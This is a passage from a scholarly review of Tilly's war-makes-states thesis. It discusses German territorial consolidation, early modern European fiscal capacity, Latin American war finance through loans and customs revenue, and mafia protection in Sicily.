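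Acharya and Lee (2018) give an explanation closer to Lane's in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*. In their model, rulers who recognize one another's borders act as a cartel. They stop competing for subjects, so each can keep taxes high. They can also profit from leaving a weak neighbour in place, much as gangs may do better by dividing up a city than by fighting over it.

### Marriage, inheritance and administration

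Gorski and Sharma (2017), in *Beyond the Tilly Thesis*, argue that early modern rulers put their families first and that their wars were limited. As more dynasties left everything to the eldest son, marriages joined territories that earlier generations would have divided. In Cantoni and colleagues' data, ruling families died out at a high rate, which supports this argument because relatives by marriage could then claim the land.

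Bellicists answer that an heir often needed an army to collect an inheritance. Brandenburg's claim to the duchy of Cleves and the county of Mark, on the lower Rhine, came from a marriage in 1591. When the ruling family there died out in 1609, a rival prince claimed the same lands. Brandenburg got the larger part because it had the stronger forces, and it also paid 600,000 guilders. A map can show when Cleves changed hands, but not how much of the gain was due to the marriage, the soldiers or the money.

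Cantoni and colleagues think the decisive advantage was administrative. They identified 39 territories that set up a Chamber, a central office that kept accounts and managed the prince's income. After a century with a Chamber, a territory ruled about 27 percent more towns on its own than before. Its risk of being sold fell by about 84 percent of the average risk, and its risk of vanishing through conflict fell to almost nothing. Its risk of dynastic extinction did not change, which supports their explanation, because better accounts would not affect whether a prince had an heir.

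Part of the benefit was military. An attack on a town raised the chance that it would soon have a new ruler by about 1.2 percentage points, but by only 0.1 points if its prince had a Chamber. Princes with Chambers also built more fortifications. Princes were more likely to set up Chambers just after the Diet demanded money for the Empire's wars, which mostly took place far from their own lands. This fits Tilly's idea of administration as a by-product of war better than his picture of a lord who crushes his neighbours. The effects built up slowly, and some disappear if the analysis allows each territory its own long-run trend, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

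War could also strengthen a German government without enlarging its territory. Bosshart and Weigand (2025), in *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, used planned troop movements to study how the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) affected German towns. They found that rulers gained power during the fighting so that they could prevent plunder and supply armies, and afterwards used that power against their parliaments.

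### The Church as model and as enemy

*Tilly Goes to Church* (Grzymala-Busse 2023) traces both the institutions of European states and the Empire's fragmentation to the medieval Church. Popes had working courts, record offices and tax collectors before most kings did. Bishops sat in royal councils and clerics wrote the king's letters, so kings could learn the Church's methods from people they already employed. England had central courts and taxation in the twelfth century, long before the military changes that Tilly emphasized.

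The popes were much less helpful to the emperors, who claimed lands on both sides of Rome. Popes excommunicated them, subsidized their enemies and declared crusades against them. Innocent IV sold Henry III of England the right to invade Sicily, which the emperor's family held. When Henry could not pay, the papacy turned to the French prince Charles of Anjou, who conquered the island. While emperors fought in Italy, German princes and cities took over taxation and justice at home, and their successors kept these powers after the papacy had weakened.

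To test this, Grzymala-Busse divided western Europe into squares 100 kilometres wide and counted the state borders that crossed each one. She then counted the popes' proxy wars, crusades, depositions of rulers and direct attacks. Between 1000 and 1350, each such conflict was associated with 0.14 to 0.18 more borders in a square, from a baseline of about two. The association is stronger between 1450 and 1750, but it disappears once she controls for Protestantism, because nearly all papal conflict in those years took place where the Reformation was contested.

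Wars among secular rulers did not reduce the number of borders in either period. The Empire's fragmentation dipped when Sweden conquered large parts of Germany in the Thirty Years' War, and then recovered.

A bellicist can reasonably reply that counting borders can miss growth caused by war. When Frederick II took Silesia from Austria, Prussia grew a great deal, but the number of borders barely changed because the frontier just moved from one side of the province to the other. A bellicist can also say that royal treasuries took their form from the Church but later grew so large because of war. The medieval evidence is harder to answer, because the popes' campaigns were largely wars, and they broke up authority in Germany and Italy.

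### The centuries in which war enlarged states

Evidence on state size for the period before about 1490 gives little support to the claim that war made states larger. For 1490 to 1790, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that war helped states that were already large take land from weaker ones, mainly outside the belt of trading cities. It does not support the idea that war eliminated small states in general. Abramson's data contain 263 states in 1490 and 215 in 1790, whereas Tilly estimated that the number fell from about 200 in 1500 to as few as 25 by 1918.

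Tilly's claim fits the period from the 1790s to the First World War much better. Using a different historical atlas, Cederman and colleagues found that concentration jumped during the Napoleonic Wars and stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century. In 1866, after a war with Austria, Prussia annexed several German states, including Frankfurt, one of the six free cities spared in 1803.

The trend then reversed. Defeat in the First World War broke up the Austrian and Ottoman empires, and concentration fell to about 0.22. It rose briefly to 0.37 during Hitler's conquests. After the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia collapsed, it fell to 0.17, leaving Europe as fragmented as it had been in the early seventeenth century. Cederman and colleagues attribute the reversal to nationalism and to international norms against conquest, neither of which Tilly's theory adequately covers.

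## War and taxation: what European revenue records show

If Tilly is right that rulers built tax offices to fight wars, states under heavier military pressure should have collected more tax per inhabitant. Treasury accounts from 1500 onwards broadly support this for Europe as a whole. But some states collected less as war became more expensive, and a few did not survive.

### Putting revenues on one scale

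Karaman and Pamuk measured fiscal capacity, a state's ability to raise revenue, as the number of days' wages per inhabitant that a government collected in a year. They first converted each year's central revenue into silver, using the currency's silver content in that year, because treasuries kept their accounts in pounds, guilders, ducats or rubles, and the silver content of these units changed over time. They then divided the result by the population and by the daily wage of an unskilled town worker in silver.

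Dividing revenue per head by a labourer's daily wage removes growth that comes only from rising prices and incomes. Suppose a government collects 20 grams of silver a head when a labourer earns 5 grams a day, or 4 days' wages. A century later it collects 60 grams, but the labourer earns 10 grams a day. Revenue per head has tripled in silver but risen only by half in days' wages, from 4 to 6.

England's revenue per head rose more than twentyfold in silver between the mid-sixteenth century and the end of the eighteenth. Measured in days' wages, it rose about tenfold, from 1.5 around 1500 to 15.5 around 1780, according to Gennaioli and Voth's *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015). In the early sixteenth century, hardly any government except those of Venice and the Low Countries collected more than 5 days' wages per head. By the late eighteenth century, the Dutch Republic collected more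 than 20, while Poland-Lithuania and the Ottoman Empire still collected fewer than 5.

The measure counts only money that reached the central treasury. It leaves out the dues that landlords kept and the labour of conscripts, such as the Russian peasants whom the army took for life. It therefore understates what rulers on the coercion-intensive path extracted.

### Why a simple correlation misleads

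States that fought more also tended to tax more, but the higher taxes may have come first. A king with a full treasury can afford wars that a poor one has to avoid. If so, war and revenue would rise together even if war did nothing to improve tax collection.

States that lost wars also disappear from the records. Suppose ten states each collect 5 days' wages per head, and then all go to war. Five raise their revenue to 9 days' wages. The other five fall to 1, and their neighbours absorb them. War has had no effect on average, but a historian who examines only the five surviving treasuries will conclude that war raised revenue by 4 days' wages per head.

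Karaman and Pamuk partly avoided this error by including Poland-Lithuania, which its neighbours had completely partitioned by 1795. But each of the twelve states in their sample held more than 1 percent of Europe's population, so it includes almost none of the small states that were most likely to disappear.

### Twelve states over three centuries

To measure the pressure of war, Karaman and Pamuk took the total casualties in each war and assigned half to each side, because using actual losses would have made defeated states appear to have fought a bigger war. They then divided each half by the length of the war and the population of the coalition. In a two-year war with 40,000 casualties, each side is assigned 20,000, or 10,000 a year. For a coalition of 20 million people, that is 0.5 casualties a year per 1,000 inhabitants. The average in their data was 0.15.

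One study used revenue figures for 217 decades of state history between 1500 and 1799, counting each state's decades separately. It compared each state with its own average and removed changes that all the states shared in a given decade. Each additional casualty per 1,000 people raised revenue by about 2 days' wages per person.

This effect is small, at about a third of a day for the average level of war pressure, when the average state collected 7.3 days. Revenue was also four to six days higher by 1800 than in the early sixteenth century, in a rise estimated as an effect of the period rather than of any one state's wars. Karaman and Pamuk suggest that war contributed to this general rise too, because many states fought at the same time and copied one another's methods. That is plausible, but better markets or bookkeeping could have produced the same pattern.

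Urbanization mattered more for revenue than a typical war did. When the share of people living in towns of at least 10,000 inhabitants rose by one percentage point, revenue rose by 0.3 to 0.5 days. A country that went from 5 to 15 percent urban would therefore have gained three to five days. Good government may also have helped towns grow, so Karaman and Pamuk repeated the analysis using urbanization fifty years earlier to predict its later level, and they still found the link.

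Revenue may have caused war rather than the reverse. One argument against this is that accidents such as a disputed succession or a diplomatic blunder usually decided when a war began, and these had little to do with that year's taxes. Rulers who started wars won only slightly more than half of them, which suggests that they often misjudged their strength. This makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

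### When assemblies helped

An assembly with power over taxation made no clear difference to revenue on average, but it did in combination with war and towns. The table shows how much extra revenue, in days' wages per person, one more casualty per 1,000 people would bring, calculated from the first of Karaman and Pamuk's published estimates.

| Share of people in towns | Ruler without such an assembly | Ruler with one |
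|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.0 | 2.1 |
| 8% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 15% | −9.4 | 2.0 |

Karaman and Pamuk attribute the pattern to what elites wanted. Landowners who depended on controlling peasants feared a strong central government, and an assembly helped them block it. Merchants had less to fear from it and could gain from a navy, so an assembly helped them agree to pay for one. By their estimate, the Habsburgs would have collected roughly four more days' wages per person without an assembly during the Thirty Years' War, when about 2 percent of people in the Austrian lands lived in towns.

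The table supports a narrower conclusion about merchants. In countries with an assembly, war raised revenue by about 2 days at every level of urbanization. Assemblies look useful in urban countries because rulers without them did so badly there. Those rulers were the kings of France after 1680, the kings of Spain after 1650 and the Ottoman sultans, so the result depends on three countries that had many other troubles. When Karaman and Pamuk instead measured how often an assembly met, the revenue from war rose somewhat with urbanization where assemblies were active.

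### Why a government would invest in tax collection

The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson offered a model of how war could encourage governments to build tax systems. A government that builds one has to consider that a rival group might later come to power and use it to enrich itself. Defence against an invader, however, benefits every group.

In a simple example, two groups have an equal chance of ruling next year, and each would pay half of a new tax that raises 100. Setting up the tax would cost the present rulers 10. In peacetime, the winner will spend all the revenue on itself, so each group expects to receive 50 and pay 50. The present rulers therefore expect no gain from the tax and will not spend 10 to create it. If war threatens, whoever rules will spend the 100 on defence. If that defence is worth 70 to each group, each gains 20 after paying its half of the tax, which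 is more than the 10 the present rulers would spend to set it up.

Besley and Persson also found that countries with a history of war have greater fiscal capacity today. But their model treats war as benefiting the whole country, which is close to the flattering view of protection that Tilly rejected. Gennaioli and Voth object that early modern wars were often private ventures by princes seeking glory. Spruk (2026) adds in *Statehood Without Capacity* that much of this research assumes sovereignty and capacity grow together, although leaders of rival factions may each do better if the state stays weak.

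### How war could strengthen one state and weaken another

Gennaioli and Voth built their model around local opposition. In it, nobles or cities collect the taxes in their own districts and keep them. A ruler who wants the money has to defeat these local powers or buy them off, and each further district costs more to win than the last. War uses up a year's revenue, and the winner takes the later revenue of both countries.

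A ruler who expects war therefore has one reason to raise more revenue and two reasons not to. More money improves the chance of winning. But the war will consume part of it, and a defeat will hand the rest to the enemy. In the simplest version of the model, each ruler chooses

revenue = (1 − 0.75 × θ) ÷ (c − λ × θ)

where θ is the chance of war, c is the cost of overcoming local opposition, and λ is how much money helps to win. Without a threat of war, revenue is 1 ÷ c.

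In this example, a united country has c = 1, a divided one has c = 1.2, and the chance of war is 40 percent. If λ is 0.5, the united country's revenue is (1 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.875. The table shows all revenues multiplied by 100.

| Situation | United country's revenue | Divided country's revenue | United country's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of war | 100 | 83 | |
| Money helps a little (λ = 0.5) | 88 | 70 | 59% |
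| Money helps more (λ = 0.82) | 104 | 80 | 70% |
| Money helps a lot (λ = 1.2) | 135 | 97 | 95% |

When money helps only a little in winning wars, the threat of war discourages both rulers from building a tax system. In the third row, the threat makes the united country collect more than it would in peace and the divided country collect less. When money helps a lot, both collect more, but the gap between them is much wider. In this version, the divided country's revenue still rises as money becomes more important. It can fall if the country also fights less effectively, because its ruler then has too little chance of winning to justify the cost.

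The spoils of war could be large, though the winner did not usually take everything. After taking Silesia, Prussia suppressed the local assembly and used salaried officials, which more than doubled the taxes collected there. During the Seven Years' War, Frederick II extracted 55 to 82 million thalers from the lands he occupied, enough to pay for a third to a half of the war.

The model also shows how tax collection could cause wars. When money hardly affects who wins, the poorer ruler gains most from attacking, because he has a fair chance of capturing a richer treasury. When money is decisive, the richer ruler has more reason to attack.

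### Did money begin to win battles?

Gennaioli and Voth argue that money became decisive during the "Military Revolution", when cannon, new fortresses and permanent armies made war much more expensive. They collected the results of 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time. After 1650, it won more often than the poorer side, and its chance of victory rose with its advantage in revenue.

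The evidence that money became more important after 1650 is weaker than one would expect from the total number of battles, because the main comparison uses only 38 battles from before 1650, against 215 from later. The estimated effect of revenue is about 40 percent larger in the later period, but the early estimate is so imprecise that the true effect may not have changed.

They then compared united and divided states. They counted a state as divided if it scored high on a combined measure of how many separate states had existed on its territory in 1300, how large it was, and how mixed its population was. Before 1650, revenue in days' wages never fell from one half-century to the next in united states, but it fell in 12.5 percent of cases in divided states. After 1650, it fell in 12.5 percent of cases in united states and 33 percent in divided states. This fits the model, but their regressions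 include only 19 half-century observations for divided states, so the 33 percent represents a handful of cases at most.

To reduce reverse causation, Gennaioli and Voth used wars among a state's neighbours to predict its own wars. A full treasury might tempt a Spanish king to attack, but it is less likely to explain a war between two other countries. States that fought more because their neighbours were at war also raised more revenue, and the estimated effect of war on revenue was about three times as large as in the simple comparison. However, neighbours' wars only weakly predicted a state's own wars in this sample, and they could have affected its taxes in other ways, such as by disrupting trade. Gennaioli and Voth treat most of their results as correlations that fit their model and do not claim to have proved it.

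### Past war deaths and modern taxes

Dincecco and Prado (2012), in *Warfare, Fiscal Capacity, and Performance*, asked whether the effects of war on taxation lasted. For 96 present-day countries, they calculated military casualties in foreign wars between 1816 and 1913 relative to the country's area. They compared these figures with the share of tax revenue from direct taxes, such as those on income and property, in the 1990s. Countries in the top tenth for casualties had a direct-tax share 22 percentage points higher than countries with no recorded casualties.

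Dincecco and Prado focused on direct taxes because a weak government finds it hard to tax the incomes and property of powerful people. They also counted casualties from 1700 to 1788 as a check, since older wars are less likely to affect modern economies directly. Several European states introduced income taxes in connection with wars. Denmark introduced a temporary one while fighting Prussia in 1848–49 and again in 1864, and the Austrian Empire introduced a permanent one in 1849, during a war in Italy.

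The share of direct taxes is an awkward measure of fiscal capacity. A government that collects very little, but mostly through an income tax, would score higher than one that collects a great deal through sales taxes. So Dincecco and Prado also looked at total taxes as a share of national output. A harder problem is the long gap between the wars and the taxes. Two world wars and the growth of the welfare state came in between, and they may have affected countries with many casualties before 1914 differently from other countries.

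The sample also largely leaves out the losers, because it consists of countries that existed in the 1990s. Dincecco and Prado recognize that if only strong independence movements won their wars and founded countries, the sample will overstate how much war helped fiscal capacity. They answer that wars of independence made up only 5 percent of the conflicts, but this does not account for older states that lost a war and vanished.

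Dincecco and Prado also disagree with Gennaioli and Voth about why wars began. They argue that a lack of money did not seriously restrain early modern kings, who fought for glory and rarely lost their thrones when defeated. If so, reverse causation is a smaller problem, but the argument fits poorly with a model in which rulers decide whether to attack by comparing revenues. Dincecco and Prado's worldwide results may also combine quite different regional patterns, since Dincecco, Fenske and Onorato (2015) found in *Is Africa Different?* that the link between past war and state development differs in Sub-Saharan Africa.

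### German towns and the sex of a noble's first child

Studying towns helps get around the problem of defeated states missing from the data, because a town usually survives when its ruler is defeated. In *Wars, Taxation, and Representation*, Becker, Ferrara and colleagues (2025) followed 2,340 German towns decade by decade from 1290 to 1710, recording wars, town councils and 28 kinds of tax. They separated simple taxes, such as tolls collected on the spot, from sophisticated ones, such as income taxes, which required registers and trained officials.

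Dortmund is an example of war leading to lasting tax increases. A twenty-month siege in 1388–89 left the town deep in debt, and the council imposed special wealth taxes in 1393, 1395 and 1396. The citizens revolted, and in 1400 they won six seats on the council. Taxes stayed higher afterward, and the town later paid for church renovations and a new tower.

Rich or well-run towns might have been more likely to get into wars, so Becker and colleagues needed a cause of war that had nothing to do with the towns. They used the sex of the first child of the most important local noble. If the child was a girl, relatives were more likely to dispute her right to inherit, and the town was more likely to be at war with another territory in the next decade. When Duke George of Bavaria-Landshut named his daughter Elisabeth as his heir, for example, a rival branch of the family refused to accept her and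 fought a destructive war from 1503 to 1505.

One additional war made citizens 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to elect the council without interference from the ruler, a large change because such elections were rare. War also added about two members to the council and made guilds 13 percentage points more likely to have seats. Towns immediately spent more on military buildings and adopted more sophisticated taxes over the long term. *Wars, Taxation and Representation*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that public spending then moved from military to civilian uses.

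This is the best evidence in these studies that war caused changes in taxation, because a child's sex is random. The main doubt is whether daughters affected towns only through war. A ruler with an uncertain succession might give citizens seats on the council to keep their loyalty, even if no one attacked. Becker and colleagues accept that their results may reflect threats to the ruler more generally. That would still support Tilly's claim that rulers under pressure bargained with people who could pay.

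The bargain did not always last or extend beyond the town. A town could gain an elected council in one war, and its prince could still turn against the territorial parliament after another, as in Bosshart and Weigand's study of the Thirty Years' War. Becker and colleagues counted kinds of tax rather than revenue, so their results cannot show how much more townspeople paid.

### Which of Tilly's paths fits the records

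Capitalized coercion fits England best, where revenue rose by far the most. England had a parliament in the sixteenth century, but it was still mostly rural and collected little. Its revenue rose sharply after towns had grown, as Tilly's emphasis on capital would suggest. France, which also combined a strong king with substantial commercial wealth, fits less well. By Karaman and Pamuk's estimates, French kings became worse at turning war into revenue as towns grew.

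On the capital-intensive path, the Dutch Republic collected the most revenue per head. It had started from a high level, and its revenue per head in silver only a little more than doubled over the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Venice had also started high, but by the late eighteenth century larger and more rural states had caught up with its revenue per head, measured in days' wages. These records support Tilly's view that merchant states could raise money early and easily but larger states later overtook them.

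The coercion-intensive path is the hardest to judge. Russia's total revenue in silver rose more than tenfold between the late seventeenth and late eighteenth centuries, even without counting the men it conscripted. Poland-Lithuania was also rural and under heavy military pressure, but its revenue stagnated. Karaman and Pamuk note that Tilly's two variables do not explain this difference. Russia's landlords had no assembly like those in Poland, where the nobles could pass reforms only unanimously and a few landowners could therefore block a tax for an army.

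*Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* lists several conditions that other scholars have added to the theory, including dense population, social cohesion and a state that was already fairly capable before the fighting began. These conditions make the theory more accurate about Europe but also harder to refute, because its defenders can usually say that a state that fought constantly and still collected little tax lacked one of them.

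## Latin America: wars paid for with foreign loans

European governments that needed money for war usually had to tax their own subjects before long, but many governments in nineteenth-century Latin America could avoid doing so. They fought often and spent heavily on war. Brazil's government, for example, spent more than two thirds of its budget on the military and debt in every year but one from 1828 to 1870. Yet few of these states built the tax offices that Tilly's theory predicts.

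In *Blood and Debt*, the sociologist Miguel Centeno (1997) studied eleven Latin American countries. He concluded that war leads to taxation only when the ruler has no easier source of money, already has officials who can collect taxes, and controls his territory with the support of a class that expects the state to defend its position. Most governments in the region went to war within a few decades of independence, before they had met any of these conditions.

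### How governments avoided taxing the rich

Customs duties were the easiest revenue to collect. A few soldiers in the main ports could secure them, and the state didn't have to survey land or inspect landowners' accounts. In the 1850s and 1860s customs supplied about three quarters of Brazil's ordinary revenue, compared with roughly a third in Britain. In Argentina the share often passed 90 percent, so naval blockades in 1827, 1839 and 1846 each caused a fiscal crisis.

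Governments also borrowed abroad. By 1830 Brazil had borrowed £4.8 million, about four times its yearly revenue. Foreign lenders then stayed away from most of the region until the 1860s, and governments found other substitutes for taxes. Peru sold guano, the seabird droppings that European farmers used as fertilizer, and in 1855 it abolished an old direct tax. Mexican ministers turned to local moneylenders, who charged 300 to 500 percent interest in emergencies.

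Printing money let a government extract wealth from its subjects without asking them and without a tax office. The price of an ounce of gold in Buenos Aires rose from 17 pesos in January 1826, during Argentina's war with Brazil, to 112 in December 1830. Someone who kept 112 pesos in notes over that period could have bought more than six ounces at the start but only one at the end.

Some ministers did try to tax wealth. In 1829 Mexico's finance minister, Lorenzo Zavala, proposed a direct tax to pay for defence against a possible Spanish invasion, and a coup backed by the wealthy overthrew his government. Brazil abandoned a census in the early 1850s because people of nearly every class suspected it would lead to taxes or conscription.

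Centeno thinks landowners resisted because a foreign victory rarely threatened their property. They feared the poor in their own countries more, and keeping the poor down did not require an expensive state. English gentry and Dutch merchants, by contrast, had feared what Spain or a Catholic king might do to them. In Tilly's terms, Latin American governments were selling protection that the wealthy did not much want.

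Low tax revenue can result from poverty as well as from rulers' avoidance of taxation. The wars of independence had wrecked mines, farms and trade, and even a ruthless ruler would have collected little. Bolivia imposed a heavy tribute on its Indian population in the 1840s, but its revenue per head was still one fortieth of Britain's.

### The Paraguayan War

In December 1864 Paraguay's dictator, Francisco Solano López, declared war on Brazil, which had backed a coup in Uruguay. A few months later his army crossed Argentine territory and brought Argentina into the war. Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay fought Paraguay together until 1870. About 310,000 people died in battle, more than in the Crimean War.

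Centeno's figures for Brazil show how its government found the money.

| Brazil | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Paper money in circulation (million milreis) | 29 (1864) | 151 (1870) |
| Real net public debt (£ million) | 4.5 (1863) | 9.3 (1871) |
| Military and debt costs as share of budget | 73% (1864) | 87% (1867) |
| Customs as share of ordinary revenue | 78% (1864) | 74% (1868) |

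The money supply grew fivefold and the debt doubled, but the sources of tax revenue hardly changed. Taxes on wealth and production brought in less than 4 percent of ordinary revenue even during the war. Brazil raised £5 million abroad in 1865 and sought another loan from the Rothschild bank in 1867. Argentina took on almost £19 million of debt between 1865 and 1876, while customs supplied 95 percent of its ordinary revenue in 1868.

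Paraguay paid for its own war. It had no foreign debt in 1864, foreign trade supplied only about 40 percent of its revenue, and the state owned some 90 percent of the land. No accounts of López's war finance survive, but he seems to have mobilized the whole country. He began with an army of about 40,000 men, larger than his three enemies' armies combined.

Paraguay lost the war. The victors dismantled its foundries and shipyards, and much of the population died or fled. Its army shrank from a peak of 70,000 men to 2,500, whose pay took a fifth of the budget. In the 1880s the government sold most of the public land.

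So the governments that borrowed won the war and destroyed the one that drew most heavily on its own people. Paraguay also shows that a ruler who relies on his subjects need not bargain with them. López needed his subjects' labour and lives, but they had little land or trade of their own to withhold, and he conceded nothing.

### Rivalry instead of war

In *War, Rivalry, and State Building in Latin America*, the political scientist Cameron Thies (2005) studied long-running rivalries between states, along with armed rivals inside each country, because he thought scholars had been wrong to focus on wars. A government that expects an attack may raise taxes and buy weapons for decades without a war starting, and a study that counts only wars will miss this. Thies found that in the twentieth century, when Latin American states seldom fought one another, governments with foreign rivals collected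 more tax.

This finding is close to Tilly's view that preparing for war did more to build states than anything else. As with the European studies, though, the higher revenue may have come first. The finding also doesn't explain why nineteenth-century governments taxed lightly even though they had both rivals and wars.

### Winners and losers

Luis Schenoni, in *Bringing War Back in* (2021), rejects the idea that Latin America's wars were too small to matter. By his count, the region had eight international wars from 1820 to 1914, and Europe had eleven. The Latin American wars lasted 25 months on average and killed 1.23 percent of the population, compared with 6 months and 0.29 percent in Europe. Describing the region as peaceful fits the twentieth century much better, since it had no major war after 1935, as Schenoni notes in Broadstreet's *How War Made the State*, a blog post about his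 later book.

He argues that war's effect on the state depended on who won. War allowed politicians in the capital to raise money and enlarge the army over the objections of provincial strongmen. After a victory, those who had opposed the effort risked looking like traitors, so they stopped fighting the central state and competed to run it. After a defeat, the state builders took the blame, and their opponents came to power and dismantled what they had built. This second outcome is harder to see in Europe, where many defeated states disappeared, than in Latin America, where they survived.

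To test this, Schenoni compared changes in revenue per head and railway mileage in defeated and undefeated countries, using 18 countries from 1865 to 1913. In his simplest model, defeat left a country with 1,719 fewer miles of railway than it would otherwise have had. He also reports that defeated states collected 70 percent less revenue per head, but his estimate implies about 41 percent less. The model uses logarithms, so its coefficient of −0.533 means that defeated states collected 0.59 times what they would otherwise have collected. The 70 percent is how much *more* an undefeated state collected. Once he controlled for exports, army size and several other differences, the estimated losses fell to 391 miles of railway and about 17 percent of revenue.

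In a stricter model, which predicts each year's revenue from the previous year's, the immediate loss is only 2 percent. But about 87 percent of any shortfall carries over into the next year, so the losses accumulate. In the long run they reach 0.022 ÷ (1 − 0.874), or about 0.17 on the logarithmic scale. That is roughly 16 percent of revenue, very close to the 17 percent from the other model.

The estimates depend on a handful of countries. Six countries in the data lost a war, but one of them, Ecuador, lost in 1863, before the data begin, and the data on Paraguay before its defeat cover only years of war. Schenoni found no sign, however, that the losers were falling behind before they lost.

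Centeno and Schenoni disagree about whether higher revenue meant that winners had learned to tax. Chile fought Peru and Bolivia from 1879 to 1883 in the War of the Pacific, occupied Lima and took the nitrate deposits of the Atacama coast. By 1900 nitrate and iodine supplied half of Chile's revenue. Centeno argues that this let the government grow without taxing Chilean landowners. He also thinks the war began because all three governments preferred fighting over nitrates to taxing their own elites. Schenoni replies that stopping smugglers and collecting duties took real administrative skill in the nineteenth century. He also points to Chile's new state railway company, which laid 2,000 miles of track in six years.

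Schenoni and Centeno also disagree about basic facts. Schenoni writes that Chile introduced an income tax during the war, while Centeno writes that its legislature repeatedly refused to pass one. On Peru, both may be right. Schenoni describes taxes on income, capital and property that Peru passed after Chile declared war in April 1879. Centeno describes a small tax on capital that failed in 1880, as Chilean troops marched on Lima, and a domestic loan that raised only 1 million of the intended 10 million soles, mostly from poorer people. Between the two episodes, Peru had lost battles, a province and its government, which fits Schenoni's account of defeat rather well.

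Schenoni better explains why Chile pulled ahead of Peru. But revenue per head can't show that winning a war made a government better at taxing its people, and Centeno's evidence remains stronger on that question.

### What default did to taxation

Borrowing does not have to weaken a tax system. Britain borrowed for every major war and then taxed its people to pay the interest. Centeno observed that Latin American governments borrowed without later imposing such taxes. In *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run*, the political scientist Didac Queralt explained how governments avoided doing so and looked for the effect on tax systems worldwide, using wars from 1816 onwards.

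Suppose a government borrows £10 million for a war at 6 percent. To pay the £600,000 it owes in interest each year, it has to find new taxes, so the loan has only postponed the work of assessing people's wealth. Now suppose it stops paying, and after some years its creditors cancel the debt in exchange for a state railway that earns £200,000 a year. The government now has to make up £200,000 a year in lost income instead of £600,000 in interest, and it has never had to find out what its richest subjects own.

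Peru made a bargain of this kind in 1889. Its foreign bondholders cancelled their claims in return for control of the state railways for 66 years, along with guano and a yearly payment. Much of the debt had paid for those railways rather than for war, but the effect on taxation was the same. In the Dominican Republic, American officials ran the customs houses from 1905 and passed on 45 percent of the receipts to the government. They may have been efficient, but their work gave the Dominican state no practice in taxing land or incomes.

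Queralt adds a political reason why taxes raised for war could last. People who paid them often won a share of power, and with it some control over how the government spent their money, so they had less reason to resist taxes in peacetime. A ruler who borrowed abroad and defaulted had not shared power with taxpayers in this way.

Queralt compared wars fought when international credit was available with wars fought after it had stopped being available. Simply comparing governments that borrowed with governments that taxed would prove little, because those already bad at taxing had the most reason to borrow. But a crisis in London could cut off credit to a government at war no matter how well it collected taxes. Wars fought without access to foreign credit increased fiscal capacity more in the long run. In later work, he found that countries that had paid for their wars from domestic resources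 still have higher taxes relative to output and stronger tax bureaucracies.

Lending crises usually hurt trade too, so some of this effect may come from lost customs revenue rather than lost loans. Either way, the ruler had to look for money at home. Latin America's history suggests that losing access to foreign loans was not enough to make governments tax landowners. For some thirty years after 1830, most of them could not borrow abroad, but they sold guano, borrowed from moneylenders and printed money first.

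### What rulers need from their subjects

These cases suggest that war leads rulers to make concessions, as Tilly describes, only when they need something their subjects can withhold and cannot get it more easily elsewhere. It matters little whether the substitute is a loan, a nitrate field or, in principle, an AI system that does the subjects' work. Need does not guarantee a bargain, however. Peru's government needed money desperately in 1880, but the country's rich did not think the state was worth saving at that price.

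Foreign arms are a more complete substitute than foreign loans. A government that borrows still has to find soldiers and, at least on paper, repay the lender. A patron may supply weapons and training in return for an alliance or raw materials, and may also guarantee the client's borders. Tilly pointed out that clients of the United States and the Soviet Union could neglect war and still survive, and put their effort into taxing and policing their own people instead. Spruk argues that even well-meant outside help has this effect if it makes it easier for local leaders to put off building a common administration.

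Tilly claimed that armies equipped from outside come to overshadow every other organization in the country, but he offered no systematic evidence for this, and nineteenth-century Latin America does not provide it. Countries there that borrowed abroad often had weak armies. Provincial strongmen kept their own militias, soldiers sold their support to whoever paid best, and Colombia's national army had 800 men in 1854. Loans and customs money could fund any faction that held the capital, whereas a Cold War patron usually equipped one army and kept supplying it.

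## Sicily, El Salvador and Medellín: rackets that did not become states

Criminal gangs control the places where more than 80 million Latin Americans live, according to a 2022 estimate reported in *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024). *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) notes that gangs also govern civilians in Italy, Britain, India and South Africa. Many punish thieves, settle disputes and collect regular fees, much as Tilly's lords did, but they have not become states. Researchers can interview the people who pay these gangs and sometimes record every payment, which they cannot do for a village in 1600.

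### What a mafioso sells

In *Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta described the mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. In an earlier essay, republished online as *Mafia* (2000), he drew on Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who travelled in Sicily and published a study of it in 1876. Sicilians had been unable to rely on the courts or the police since at least the sixteenth century, which made them wary of doing business with one another. The mafia developed where people distrusted each other but an ambitious man could still get ahead, as on the estates of absentee landlords in western Sicily.

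A livestock seller quoted in *Mafia Insurance Is for Life*, an article on a website about organized crime, said that he and the butcher each know the other wants to cheat, so they pay a third man, "Peppe", a percentage to make them agree. Suppose an animal is worth 80 to the seller and 100 to the butcher. If neither trusts the other, they don't trade and lose a possible gain of 20. If Peppe guarantees the deal for 5, they have 15 left to share.

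A victim of plain extortion pays only to be left alone, and would be better off if the collector disappeared. The butcher and the seller, however, would be worse off without Peppe, at least until they learned to trust each other. They could then keep his 5 for themselves, so Peppe has an interest in making sure that deals without him sometimes go wrong. Gambetta argued that mafiosi both exploit distrust and reinforce it. Buying a guarantee is sensible for each client, but Sicilians as a whole stay poorer because so few can deal with strangers.

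The mafia's most important activity, in his view, was enforcing monopolies over things such as land, water, markets and ports. A fruit dealer who pays a mafioso may therefore be paying to keep rivals out as well as to stay safe. *Institutional Mistrust, Instrumental Trust, and the Privatization of Law* similarly argues that mafia rules favour the mafia's members and outside backers at everyone else's expense.

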